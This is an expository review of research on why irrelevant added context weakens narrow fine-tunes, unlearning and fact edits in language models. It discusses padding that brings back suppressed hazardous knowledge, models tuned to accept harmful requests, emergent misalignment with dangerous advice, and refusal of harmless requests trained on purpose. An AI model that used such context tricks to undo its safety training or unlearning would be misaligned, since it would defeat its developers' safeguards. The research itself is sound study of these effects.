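# Why irrelevant context weakens narrow fine-tuning, unlearning and model edits

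## Narrow interventions and irrelevant context

A narrow intervention is a small change to a trained language model that targets one behaviour, topic or fact. For example, a developer may train a model to refuse a class of dangerous requests, remove its knowledge of hazardous biology, or update it to name a company's new chief executive. Retraining the whole model for each change would cost too much, so developers adjust the existing model and check that the adjustment worked.

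Researchers usually test a narrow intervention by asking the model short questions, each on its own. In practice, the same questions often come with much more text. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists retrieved passages, tool results and snippets of earlier conversation among the material that now accompanies a user's question. Some interventions that pass the short test weaken when such text is added, even if it is irrelevant to the question, and researchers disagree about why.

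### How a transformer processes a prompt

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It represents each token of the prompt as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position. The running total is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define as the sum of the original token vector and the output of all the previous layers. For a single layer and a single token position the step is

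h(new) = h(old) + a + m

where h is the residual-stream vector, a comes from the layer's attention heads and m from its MLP, a small feed-forward network. The MLP works on each position separately. Only attention moves information from one token to another.

An attention head uses a query, a key and a value vector for each token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. Every extra token therefore takes a share of a fixed total. Information also flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the model's representation of a request can depend on text placed before it but not on text placed after it. Text after the request can still change what the model computes later.

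The model stores the keys and values of all the tokens it has processed in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. Loos and Eberle (2026) point out in *KV-Cache Patching* that earlier tokens influence later ones through these stored vectors, so a researcher can copy the cache from one model into another and see which behaviours transfer.

A chat model's prompt is one long sequence of tokens. According to Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates*, control tokens mark where the system prompt and the user's turn begin and end, and in most models another marker opens the assistant's turn. This fixed formatting is called the chat template. Two models fine-tuned from the same base can use different markers, and either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. The template tokens stay the same whatever the topic of a conversation, so they are the one thing that every example in a fine-tuning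 set shares.

### What each intervention changes

Full fine-tuning continues training on new examples and can change every weight in the network. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation, a variant that trains far fewer numbers and is used in many of the experiments on narrow interventions. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds a correction ΔW, the product of two thin matrices of sizes d × r and r × k. Only the thin matrices are trained. The rank r can be as low as one or two even in GPT-3, where a matrix can be 12,288 numbers wide. A square matrix of that width holds about 151 million numbers, and a rank-2 correction to it has about 49,000. Low-rank corrections can still change behaviour a great deal. With LoRA at rank 32, Loos and Eberle made models always answer in German, refuse harmless requests or give bad medical advice.

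Unlearning tries to remove specific knowledge and keep the rest. One common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains on two collections of text, which *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) calls forget data and retain data. On the forget data, training pushes the model's internal vectors towards a random direction, which scrambles the information that later layers would have used. On the retain data, it keeps the vectors close to those of the original model. Training minimises L = L(forget) + α · L(retain), where each term is an average squared distance and α sets the balance between them. *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), an entry in an unlearning competition, describes RMU as changing weights in only three neighbouring layers. Neither term covers a question on the forbidden topic that follows pages of unrelated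 prose, unless the data include such text.

Fact editing targets a single association. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced the recall of facts to MLPs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Their editing method, ROME, treats one matrix in such an MLP as a lookup table. The input is a key vector for the subject, and the output is a value vector for what the model associates with it. (These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention.) To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME computes the key for "Space Needle", searches for a value vector that makes "Paris" the likely continuation, and adjusts the matrix so that the key retrieves the new vector, while disturbing other entries as little as possible. A successor, MEMIT, spreads such edits over several layers and can insert many facts at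 once.

The key, however, varies with the tokens that come before the subject's name. Meng and colleagues accounted for this by averaging the key over 50 random openings, each 2 to 10 tokens long. A ten-page document in front of the name is far longer than any of those openings.

These interventions all have narrow aims, but their effects can be wider. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran random web text through models before and after narrow fine-tuning and compared the residual-stream vectors at the first five tokens. The text was unrelated to the training topic, yet the average difference was enough to identify that topic. When they added a scaled copy of the difference to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking, a request for a joke produced text about cakes. Narrow training can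 therefore leave traces in a model's activations even on inputs where its visible behaviour has not changed. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of these traces.

The standard tests would miss most of this because their prompts contain only the request. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, observe that earlier work on editing typically measured the probability of the new fact with no preceding text. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, make the same observation about safety evaluations. Researchers usually test unlearning with a multiple-choice exam. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, scored eight methods on the biology questions of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge on which guessing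 earns 25%, and used a short general-knowledge exam to check whether the models had kept their other abilities.

### Kinds of added text

Padding here means text that should not change the right answer. A distractor is text related to the question, or to an edited fact's old answer, that pulls the model towards a different reply. The distinction matters because a model should respond to evidence in its prompt.

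Kukreja and colleagues put various sentences in front of "The capital of Germany is" and recorded the change in the logit of "Berlin", the raw score that the model converts into a probability. A sentence naming Berlin as the capital raised the logit by 4.8, and one naming Munich lowered it by 2.6. "The capital of France is Paris" contains no information about Germany, but it raised the logit by 1.8, presumably because it shows the kind of answer wanted. Irrelevant text lowered the logit, by 0.2 for the single word "Calculator", 1.1 for "Computers are useful" and 2.3 for a longer sentence about computers, nearly as much as the false sentence about Munich. These figures are for one question, but in their wider experiments, too, irrelevant text disturbed models that nobody had fine-tuned.

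Studies of narrow interventions use five main kinds of added text:

- Random tokens, which Hadeliya and colleagues drew from the model's own vocabulary, have no meaning. They are also unlike almost anything a model meets in training.
- Coherent unrelated prose has no connection with the request. Hadeliya and colleagues used fiction from five genres.
- Foreign-script filler is just as irrelevant to a multiple-choice question, though it may hint at the language of the reply. Jang and colleagues tried English, Latin and Hindi filler, and the Hindi text brought back much of what one unlearning method had suppressed.
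- Related distractors carry associations with another answer. For an edit that turns Michael Jordan into a soccer player, Park and colleagues wrote a sentence about FIBA, which regulates international basketball.
- Repeated question-answer examples are evidence of what sort of reply belongs in the conversation. The sentence about Paris is a one-line case.

Only random tokens and unrelated prose are completely irrelevant, though filler in a foreign script is nearly so. Examples of a different behaviour are relevant context. If fifty of them override a fine-tune, the model has followed a pattern in its prompt, as it does when it learns a new task from examples. Some published padding is partly relevant. Hadeliya and colleagues also padded prompts with descriptions of other tasks, and a prompt that contains twenty tasks is no longer clearly a request for one of them.

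How closely distractors resemble the evidence matters more than how many there are. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), a model had to retrieve a numeric code from among 20, 50 or 100 other sentences. Accuracy stayed at 100% when those sentences were about a "backup code" in the same format, but fell to between 0 and 7% when they repeated the evidence's wording with a different number. When only one of 50 distractors repeated the wording, accuracy fell to 67%, and with two it fell to 33%. It is hard to call these errors a failure to ignore irrelevant text, because nothing in the wording favours one number over another.

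Padding can also mean the special tokens that make all the prompts in a batch equally long, which is a separate matter from added text. Software normally masks these tokens so that they have no influence, and leaving them unmasked is a software fault. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) did so on purpose in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* and found that four or more unmasked tokens could ruin the output of older and smaller models such as Llama 2, while Gemma models held up well.

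### The retained effect

Since padding disturbs untuned models too, a drop in a tuned model's score proves little by itself. The comparison needs a control. Let B be the measured score, such as accuracy or the rate of refusal, and let c be the added context. The effect of the intervention in that context is the gap between the tuned and the untuned model, given the same text:

E(c) = B(tuned, c) − B(untuned, c)

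The retained effect is the share of the clean-prompt gap that survives:

R(c) = E(c) / E(no context)

In a hypothetical case, a shop fine-tunes a model on its returns policy, and accuracy on questions without added text rises from 50% to 90%. Someone then places a chapter of a novel before each question, and the tuned model's accuracy drops to 60%. This test can't show whether the fine-tune has failed, because it didn't measure the original model's accuracy with the chapter added.

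| | Clean prompt | With the chapter, if the untuned model also suffers | With the chapter, if the untuned model is unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Untuned model | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Effect E | 40 points | 40 points | 10 points |
| Retained effect R | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

The tuned model scores 60% in both the middle and last columns. In the middle column, the chapter made both models worse by the same amount, so the fine-tune's effect is intact. In the last column, three quarters of that effect is gone.

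Real figures can also mislead without the control. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model to accept harmful requests, which raised its acceptance rate from 0 to 100%. When a system prompt told the models to refuse, the tuned model accepted 26.2% of requests and the untuned model still accepted none, so R is 0.26. When the prompt told them to comply, the tuned model stayed at 100% but the untuned model rose to 76.1%, so R is 0.24. The two prompts shrank the effect by almost the same amount, but the tuned model's score alone would have shown only the first reduction. Both prompts are instructions, so neither result is evidence about padding.

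The ratio has its own weakness when scores are near chance. Jang and colleagues measured 66.5% on the WMDP biology questions for an untuned model and about 30% after RMU, an effect of roughly −36 points. If some padding were so disruptive that both models could only guess, the gap would vanish and R would fall to zero, even though the unlearned model had revealed none of the suppressed knowledge. Anyone who reports R should also report both models' scores.

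### Three meanings of "localized"

Researchers often describe narrow interventions as localized, and they can mean three quite different things.

The change may sit in certain weights. ROME alters one matrix, and RMU alters three layers.

The behaviour may depend on certain token positions. When Loos and Eberle copied the KV cache between tuned and untuned models, a few positions accounted for most of the shift in several trained behaviours, and some of those positions were in the chat template.

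The behaviour may instead appear only on certain kinds of input. Zhao and colleagues measure this by subtracting the average score under other prompts from the score under the system prompt used in training. A large difference means the behaviour is tied to its training context. Which inputs trigger the behaviour can depend on accidental patterns in the data. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found models that rejected true facts when a question came in a particular format, because separate batches of training data had linked format to content.

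None of these implies the others. Loos and Eberle fine-tuned every linear module in the network, which spreads the change across the weights about as widely as LoRA allows, yet many of the resulting behaviours still depended on a few tokens. The distinction matters for padding, which does not change the weights. Padding can change the vectors at later positions, reduce the attention those positions receive, or move the whole prompt out of the region where the behaviour applies.

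### Four explanations

Researchers have offered four explanations of why added text weakens a narrow intervention. First, training may have covered only short, familiar prompts, leaving the model's behavior on other inputs unspecified. Second, padding may cause dilution, in which the relevant tokens receive less attention as their share of the context shrinks. Third, when the added text consists of examples, their pattern may outweigh the effect of brief training. Fourth, long and unusual inputs may degrade everything a model does, with or without tuning, in which case the intervention has no special weakness.

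## The view that training covered only short, familiar prompts

Fine-tuning lowers a loss, a number that is high when the model finds the wanted replies unlikely. For a training set D, in which each prompt x comes with a wanted reply y, the usual loss is

L(θ) = the average over D of −log p(y | x; θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights. Only prompts in D enter this average. Suppose every prompt in D is a short request with nothing around it. One possible model gives the new reply wherever the request appears, and another gives it only when the request opens the conversation. Both have the same loss, and they differ only on padded prompts, which D does not contain.

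Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) applies the term to any training process that can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training domain. The paper gives examples from computer vision, medical imaging and genomics, among other fields, in which such models behaved very differently in use. Held-out data don't reveal these differences, because a developer who sets aside a tenth of the short prompts for testing still tests only on short prompts. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats it as true by definition that a training objective using data from one distribution does not determine performance on any other.

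The argument is especially strong for narrow interventions. The model learned to answer long prompts in pretraining and general post-training, and a few hundred short examples do not directly train it to answer them differently. On this view, padding leaves the fine-tune intact but makes the input unlike the fine-tuning examples, and the model still has its old behaviour for such inputs. If that is right, a tuned model should answer a padded prompt much as the untuned model does, and adding padded prompts to the training set should fix the problem.

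So far this shows only that training could produce a model whose new behaviour depends on context. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does so in practice.

### Behaviour tied to the form of a prompt

Murray and colleagues describe a problem they call chunky post-training. Developers assemble post-training data from separate datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. The prompts in a chunk often share a style too, and a model can lower its loss by responding to that style. The problem can be studied in Tülu 3 because its developers released all its training data. The word "elucidate" appears in that data about 2,000 times, 85% of them in a single coding dataset, and the finished model sometimes answers formally worded questions about language with code. The model also tends to end its solutions to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct". The phrase follows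 93% of such problems in the training data, and models trained on versions of the data without the phrase never used it. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found the same link by searching for features of prompts and replies that occur together.

A model's behavior can depend on very small details of a prompt's form. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, often says a true sum is wrong and then gives the same sum as the correct answer. Murray and colleagues asked it about one sum in dozens of phrasings, 20 times each.

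| Question | Replies that rejected the sum |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is 2+5=7? Please confirm. | 95% |
| Is two+5=7? | 65% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is (2+5)=7? | 0% |
| Is two+five=seven? | 0% |

They saw no clear rule of syntax or formatting that separates the phrasings.

Murray and colleagues traced a similar fault in Tülu 3 to its source. One dataset of about 11,000 prompts trains the model to push back against users, and about 250 of those prompts ask when someone invented a thing they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The finished model also denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, which he did. The 250 examples fit the rule "reject false claims about inventions" and the rule "reject questions of this form" equally well. Murray and colleagues then trained new models with fewer of these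 examples, or with added questions about true inventions and their correct answers, which fit only the first rule. Either change made the models reject fewer true facts, and they still rejected more than 90% of false claims.

### Adding context to Tülu 3

The same researchers then asked Tülu 3 about true inventions in the format that provokes rejection, but put earlier exchanges between a user and an assistant before the question. In some exchanges the assistant rejected an invention, as in the problem data, and in others it accepted a true one. A third set came from unrelated datasets, some on similar subjects and some not.

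The model rejected true facts less often as more tokens were added. Examples of acceptance lowered the rejection rate and examples of rejection raised it, but in every condition the rate stayed well below that for the question alone. The model was less likely to reject a true fact after ten examples of rejection than after one example of correct behaviour. The pattern in the examples cannot easily explain this, because ten rejections in a row should make another more likely.

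Murray and colleagues write that the effect "presumably comes from pulling the model away from its training distribution". Tülu 3 had learned the invention question without a conversation before it. They add that the longer prompt may bring out behaviour from other, longer-form parts of the training data. In another experiment, they showed that a change of form can cause such a switch by restyling 1,500 logic questions to look like the data-extraction tasks in Tülu 3's training set. Tülu 3's replies became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%, while Qwen2, a model from another developer, changed little.

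The experiment did not test the presumed mechanism, and other explanations fit the result. Dilution, for example, would also make the effect grow with length. The experiment also lacked a control, which should have been a model trained without the 250 questions and given the same contexts. A direct test would put unrelated exchanges before those questions during training and check whether the rejections then survive added context.

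Here padding removed an unwanted behaviour. Training computes the loss the same way whether or not a behaviour is wanted, so whatever weakens an accidental behaviour should also weaken a deliberate safety fine-tune. Tests on prompts without padding can therefore exaggerate both a model's faults and its safeguards.

System prompts had a similar effect, but the cause is harder to identify. Murray and colleagues repeated their automated search for failures in Claude with the published system prompts that Anthropic uses for it. They found fewer failures, and those they did find were harder to reproduce. They mention two possible explanations: the prompts add a lot of text, and they also contain detailed instructions about how Claude should behave, which may counter the failures directly. Testing a system prompt of the same length with no instructions about behaviour would help to separate the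 two.

### Trivial restrictions on style

*One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested short instructions instead of padding. It asked models 40 questions, such as how vaccines work, with and without a trivial restriction, such as a ban on commas or on the word "the". In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4o rated the restricted answers of seven instruction-tuned models 17% to 48% less comprehensive than the unrestricted ones. Just forbidding openers such as "Certainly!" made one Qwen model's answers 40% less comprehensive. Ten human raters, who did not know which answers were restricted, confirmed that the restricted answers lacked information.

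Unlike the Tülu 3 experiment, this study had a control. The researchers gave the same restrictions to three base models, which had not yet been instruction-tuned.

| Model | Change in base model | Change in instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −8% | −26% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +7% | −48% |
| Mistral 7B | −11% | −17% |

For Llama and Qwen, most of the loss appears only after instruction tuning, but for Mistral the gap is just six points. On unrestricted questions, Llama's tuned model scored 8.9 out of 10 and its base model scored 6.4. With the restrictions, they scored 6.6 and 5.9. The tuned model's lead therefore fell from 2.5 points to 0.7, a retained effect of about 0.28. This is a rough estimate because GPT-4o never compared base and tuned answers directly.

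Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning teaches a narrow set of answer templates, and that a model gives a minimal reply when a restriction blocks the template. The models still had the underlying ability, since when they first answered freely and then rewrote the answer under the restriction, the rewritten answers were 59% to 96% as long as the originals.

This resembles the coverage argument, but a ban on commas is an instruction, so unlike padding, it changes the task. The researchers also argue against one explanation based on unfamiliar text, that long answers without commas are too improbable for a model to write. They measured perplexity, which is higher for text that a model assigns a lower probability. For the base versions of Llama and Mistral, the perplexity of the full rewrites was only 1.15 and 1.51 times that of ordinary answers. Qwen's ratio was higher,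 at 2.54, but for its base model the short, collapsed answers had even higher perplexity than the full rewrites. This is good evidence that improbable replies are not the main cause. It does not count against the coverage argument, which concerns unfamiliar prompts, since questions that forbid commas are presumably rare in instruction-tuning data.

### Training on padded prompts

If the problem is that training left out some kinds of prompts, adding them should solve it. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, tried this with reasoning models, which learn in post-training to write out long chains of reasoning and check them before answering. They first showed that irrelevant text shortens the chains. On olympiad maths problems, Qwen3.5-27B wrote an average of 28,771 tokens when given the problem alone and 16,415 when passages from Shakespeare's plays came first. Its accuracy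 fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. In the chains that the researchers read, a related model briefly noted that the plays were irrelevant and moved on, which suggests that the added text did not confuse the models. Most of the missing reasoning would have come after the first candidate answer, where a model normally checks its work.

Rodionov and colleagues then fine-tuned a smaller model, Olmo 3 7B, on a tenth of its original reasoning data. They added up to 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare or unrelated conversation to the start of about three quarters of the examples. They tested the model on 500 maths problems with twice as much padding.

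| | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens, after Shakespeare | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 2,671 | 1,908 | 94.5% | 91.4% |
| After the extra training | 2,869 | 2,806 | 96.1% | 93.8% |

After the extra training, padding shortened the reasoning by only 2%, down from 29%, but accuracy barely benefited. The drop in accuracy shrank from 3.1 points to 2.3 with Shakespeare as padding, and grew from 5.4 to 6.3 with unrelated conversation. These changes are small, since one point is only five problems. The narrow range of training prompts seems to explain the shorter reasoning well, but something else must account for much of the lost accuracy.

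### Fine-tunes that spread

Fine-tuning often changes behaviour far beyond the training data, which is hard to explain if behaviour is tied to the training prompts. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour behaves badly in general. Models trained to write insecure code have praised Nazis and given dangerous medical advice, though their training data contained only coding tasks. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect appears across model families and sizes, even with rank-1 LoRA corrections, and researchers still disagree about why narrow data generalise so broadly. The loss doesn't constrain behaviour on other prompts, and that behaviour can change because every prompt runs through the same altered weights.

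The spread can depend on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but much of this effect reflected a difference in reply length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, further training could repeatedly misalign and realign the models.

The coverage view therefore needs a way to predict which untrained prompts a fine-tune will affect. Otherwise it can explain any result, by counting a padded prompt as far from the training data if padding weakens the fine-tune and as close if it doesn't.

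Part of the answer may be what else is in the training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mix was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of standard test questions. The rate rose to 25% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. When the training data contain only insecure code, bad behaviour on other topics does not raise the loss. Once ordinary conversations are added, it does, so the loss is lowest for a model that misbehaves only on prompts that look like coding tasks.

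Deliberate interventions often include contrasting data of this kind. RMU uses retain data to keep an unlearned model unchanged on ordinary text, and Tülu 3's 250 invention questions were mixed with about 940,000 other examples. A hazardous question at the end of ten pages of ordinary prose may resemble the retain data more than the forget data. If so, the training that protects a model's general abilities would also make the unlearning easier to disrupt.

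This view also needs a measure of how far a prompt is from the training prompts, and similarity of wording is a poor one. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four models on harmless advice to keep and share research data, then asked about the private data of app users. Misaligned answers rose from at most 2.4% to between 12% and 31%, while results on general safety tests changed little. Rewording the questions reduced the effect but did not remove it. Before fine-tuning, the models already had similar representations for the privacy questions and the training questions, and fine-tuning shifted both in similar directions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report that greater overlap between the activations for training and test prompts at the last prompt token correlated with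 more similar shifts during fine-tuning. For system prompts, Zhao and colleagues found that a trained behaviour spread less when its training context was further from the model's default persona.

These results suggest a way to test the coverage view on padding. A researcher could compare the untuned model's internal representations of padded prompts and training prompts, then use their similarity to predict how much of the effect will remain before measuring it. If the behaviour also disappeared on padded prompts that were close to the training prompts by this measure, missing coverage would be an unlikely cause.

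## Which prompt tokens carry a fine-tuned behaviour

When fine-tuning changes a model's answers to unrelated questions, the change may depend on something those questions share with the training prompts. The fixed text around the request is an obvious candidate, since nearly every conversation with a model uses the same chat template and many use the same system prompt. If the behaviour depends mainly on those tokens, the effect of padding should depend on where the padding sits relative to them.

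### Generating from another model's cache

Loos and Eberle looked for the tokens that matter using KV-cache patching. Fine-tuning can change a reply in two ways. It can alter the keys and values that the model stores while it processes the prompt, and it can alter the choice of words once the answer has begun. Normally both happen together. Patching separates them by having one model process the prompt and another write the answer:

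1. The source model processes the prompt and stores a key and a value for every token at each layer.
2. The researcher copies this cache into the target model, which has the same architecture and tokenizer.
3. The target model generates the answer with its own weights, but when it attends to the prompt it uses the source model's keys and values.

Copying the fine-tuned model's cache into the untuned model shows whether the cache is enough to produce the behaviour, and copying in the other direction shows whether the fine-tuned model still produces the behaviour without its own cache.

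Loos and Eberle copied the cache from the source model to the target model at three levels of coverage. The lowest level covers every prompt token except the last, which the target processes itself. The middle level covers the whole prompt. The source processes the last token to supply its key and value, and the target also processes it to choose the first word of the answer. The highest level covers the answer too. Each time the target chooses a token, the source processes that token and supplies the key and value that the target uses from then on.

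They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on 12 tasks. Each task had 43 to 150 test prompts, and they sampled 20 replies to each prompt.

| Type of behaviour | Trained tasks | Untuned model with the fine-tuned model's cache | Fine-tuned model with the untuned model's cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventions | Answer in German; write in lowercase; refuse harmless requests; reason step by step when told to give only a number | Mostly shows the behaviour | Mostly loses it |
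| Dispositions | Give misaligned answers after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice; agree with false claims | Often shows it, especially when the cache covers the whole prompt | Mostly loses it |
| Capabilities | Extract shipping records in a house format; parse sentences into labelled trees; transcribe Georgian; transcribe Hungarian | Mostly can't do the task | Mostly still can |

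Qwen2.5 never gave misaligned answers before it was trained on bad medical advice, but it gave them 7.2% of the time afterwards. When the untuned model used the fine-tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the answer, it gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time.

There were exceptions. The lowercase habit reached only about 48% in the untuned Qwen2.5. Llama kept reasoning step by step even with the untuned model's cache, but the untuned Llama already did this fairly often. Record extraction and parsing got worse when the untuned model also supplied the cache for the answer, and 17% to 41% of the parsing answers collapsed into repetition.

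The split makes sense given what the untuned models could already do. They could write German or refuse a request when prompted to, so the fine-tune only had to change the cached prompt so that it triggered an existing ability. Loos and Eberle compare this to steering. The house format for shipping records, however, uses key names and codes that appear only in the training data. Other researchers have optimised a cache to carry new abilities for reasoning tasks, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't seem to put new abilities there.

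Safety training may depend on the cache too. Loos and Eberle report that Lin, Liu and colleagues, in *To Cache or Not to Cache* (2026), gave instruction-tuned models the caches of their base models, and that most of the models became more harmful.

### Evidence from cache sharing

Engineers have run similar experiments to save computation, since one model could process a document and several fine-tuned models could reuse its work to answer questions. In *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, Rajput (2026) trained two LoRA corrections for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one for arithmetic and one for answering questions about supplied text. The untuned model then processed every prompt token except the last. The final column here shows the share of the fine-tune's gain that remained.

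| Task | Untuned model | Fine-tuned model, own cache | Fine-tuned model, untuned cache | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 8.4 | 54.4 | 49.8 | 0.90 |
| Questions on about 2,000 tokens of text | 42.7 | 69.4 | 62.8 | 0.75 |
| Questions on about 8,000 tokens of text | 43.3 | 72.5 | 67.9 | 0.84 |

The arithmetic share is probably too high, because the untuned model scored badly after hitting the length limit on every problem. Still, most of each gain came from the fine-tuned weights at the last prompt token and during the answer. The untuned cache caused no measurable loss with only 700 tokens of text.

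*DroidSpeak* (2024) reports worse results with other models. Accuracy fell sharply when one fine-tuned model used another's entire cache, although on average only 11% of layers were sensitive to the swap. How much a capability depends on the cache therefore varies with the models and the task.

Few of these experiments involve large models. In *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (2026), an updated version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 97.92% at 32,000 tokens whether it used its own cache or its predecessor's. That is further evidence that capabilities can survive a cache swap, but the update was not a narrow intervention and the test did not measure conventions or dispositions.

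### The pivotal tokens

To find out which tokens mattered, Loos and Eberle extended the copied cache one token at a time. After k tokens they compared the target model's next-token probabilities with those of the two unpatched models:

s(k) = D(untuned) / (D(untuned) + D(tuned))

Each D is an average KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The score is 0 when the patched model matches the untuned model and 1 when it matches the fine-tuned one.

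In Qwen2.5, the score jumped at a few places in the prompt instead of climbing steadily, as it would if every token contributed equally. For several behaviours, including German and lowercase, it rose quickly within the system prompt, particularly at some template tokens, the word "Qwen" and the comma after it. The user's request added little. The template tokens between the request and the answer added a further shift, moderate for most conventions and large for dispositions. Much of this shift came from the last prompt token, which is the only difference between the lowest and middle levels of coverage.

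Qwen3.5 had no system prompt in these tests. When the untuned model used the fine-tuned model's cache for everything up to the end of the request, the score for conventions and dispositions was still between 0.02 and 0.17. Almost all of the shift came from the nine template tokens after the request.

All these pivotal tokens were identical in every training example, so a change at one of them lowers the loss on every example, while a change at a word in one request lowers it only for that request. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning can therefore "write" a behaviour into a few constant positions. However, their score measures probabilities along a fixed text, and a shift in probabilities need not produce the full behaviour. Zhao and colleagues replaced residual-stream vectors instead of the cache and also found that trained behaviours depended on system-prompt and assistant-header tokens.

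### The Piggyback Hypothesis

Zhao, Wu and colleagues proposed a related explanation of emergent misalignment in *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* (2026), four months before that work on personas. Their hypothesis is that a behaviour learned on narrow data reaches unrelated questions through the cached template tokens that come with every question. This would explain why a model trained on insecure code also gives bad medical advice, because the same template surrounds the code and the medical question even though they have little else in common.

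As Loos and Eberle describe the experiments, Zhao, Wu and colleagues replaced the misaligned models' cache with the untuned model's cache for all positions before the user's question. The models became aligned again, even though the fine-tuned weights still processed the question. The same swap made a model trained to give terse answers write long ones.

Token-regularized fine-tuning applies the same idea during training. It adds a penalty that keeps the keys and values at template positions close to those of the untuned model. This reduced the unwanted spread of behaviour. The result is stronger evidence than patching alone because it shows that limiting changes at these tokens affects what the model learns.

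The same penalty could be a drawback when a developer wants a behaviour to generalise. A safety fine-tune, for example, should apply to dangerous requests that look nothing like its training examples, and the template may help it do so.

### Facts depend on the words of the request

Newly learned facts follow a different pattern. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) trained four models on invented facts about films, such as which actors starred together, then ran the fine-tuned weights at some token positions and the original weights at the rest. Unlike patching the cache, this changes which model does the computation at each position and leaves earlier results in place.

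The positions that mattered most were the first actor's name and the last token before the answer. Using the fine-tuned weights at only these two positions recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance, while using them at all other positions recovered almost none. In some cases, one of the two positions was enough.

A template token can't identify the actor in the question, so the model has to use the name. Anything that changes how the model represents that name, including text before it, should then affect a fact fine-tune. Part of the learned information also enters the computation at the first actor's name, whereas the words of the request added little for conventions and dispositions.

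### Traces of fine-tuning on unrelated text

When a user adds a chapter of a novel to a prompt, the fine-tuned weights process the chapter too and may leave traces of the training there. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They measured how readable the traces were by asking an AI agent to work out what each model had been trained to do.

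The agent identified the broad objective in 91% of cases when it had the activation differences on unrelated web text and could ask the models up to five questions. An agent without the differences identified it in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. The traces were clearest near the start of a text. Later positions, up to the 128th token, generally carried less information but still had some.

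The researchers suspected overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by shifting its activations towards baking on every input. To test this, they removed the shift from three small models by substituting the original model's activations along that direction. All three became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. The Qwen and Llama models also became better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if the shift had been harmful there. Gemma's result on web text was unclear.

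Adding one ordinary web document for every ten training documents substantially weakened the traces, and when there were equal numbers of each, the agent mostly failed. The added documents also made the models learn the intended false facts less firmly, though the drop was large only for Llama. Ordinary chat tuning, which uses varied data, left little or no trace.

This resembles the cache experiments, where the tokens common to all training examples carried much of the behaviour. The data mix could therefore also affect how a fine-tuned model responds to padding. A model trained only on narrow data may apply the same shift to the padding and the request alike. Training on mixed data favours a shift that depends on the content of the request, so unrelated text around the request might matter more. Minder and colleagues did not test this.

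### Stronger training relies less on the cache

The division between conventions in the cache and capabilities in the weights depends on how the developer trains the model. Loos and Eberle fine-tuned Qwen2.5 to answer in German, using different learning rates (the size of each training step) and comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning. They gave each fine-tuned model the untuned model's cache for all but the last prompt token.

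| Training | Learning rate | Replies still in German |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.00001 | about 0% |
| LoRA | 0.0001 | 64% |
| LoRA | 0.0002 | 86% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.000001 | about 0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00001 | 60–62% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00003 | 97% |
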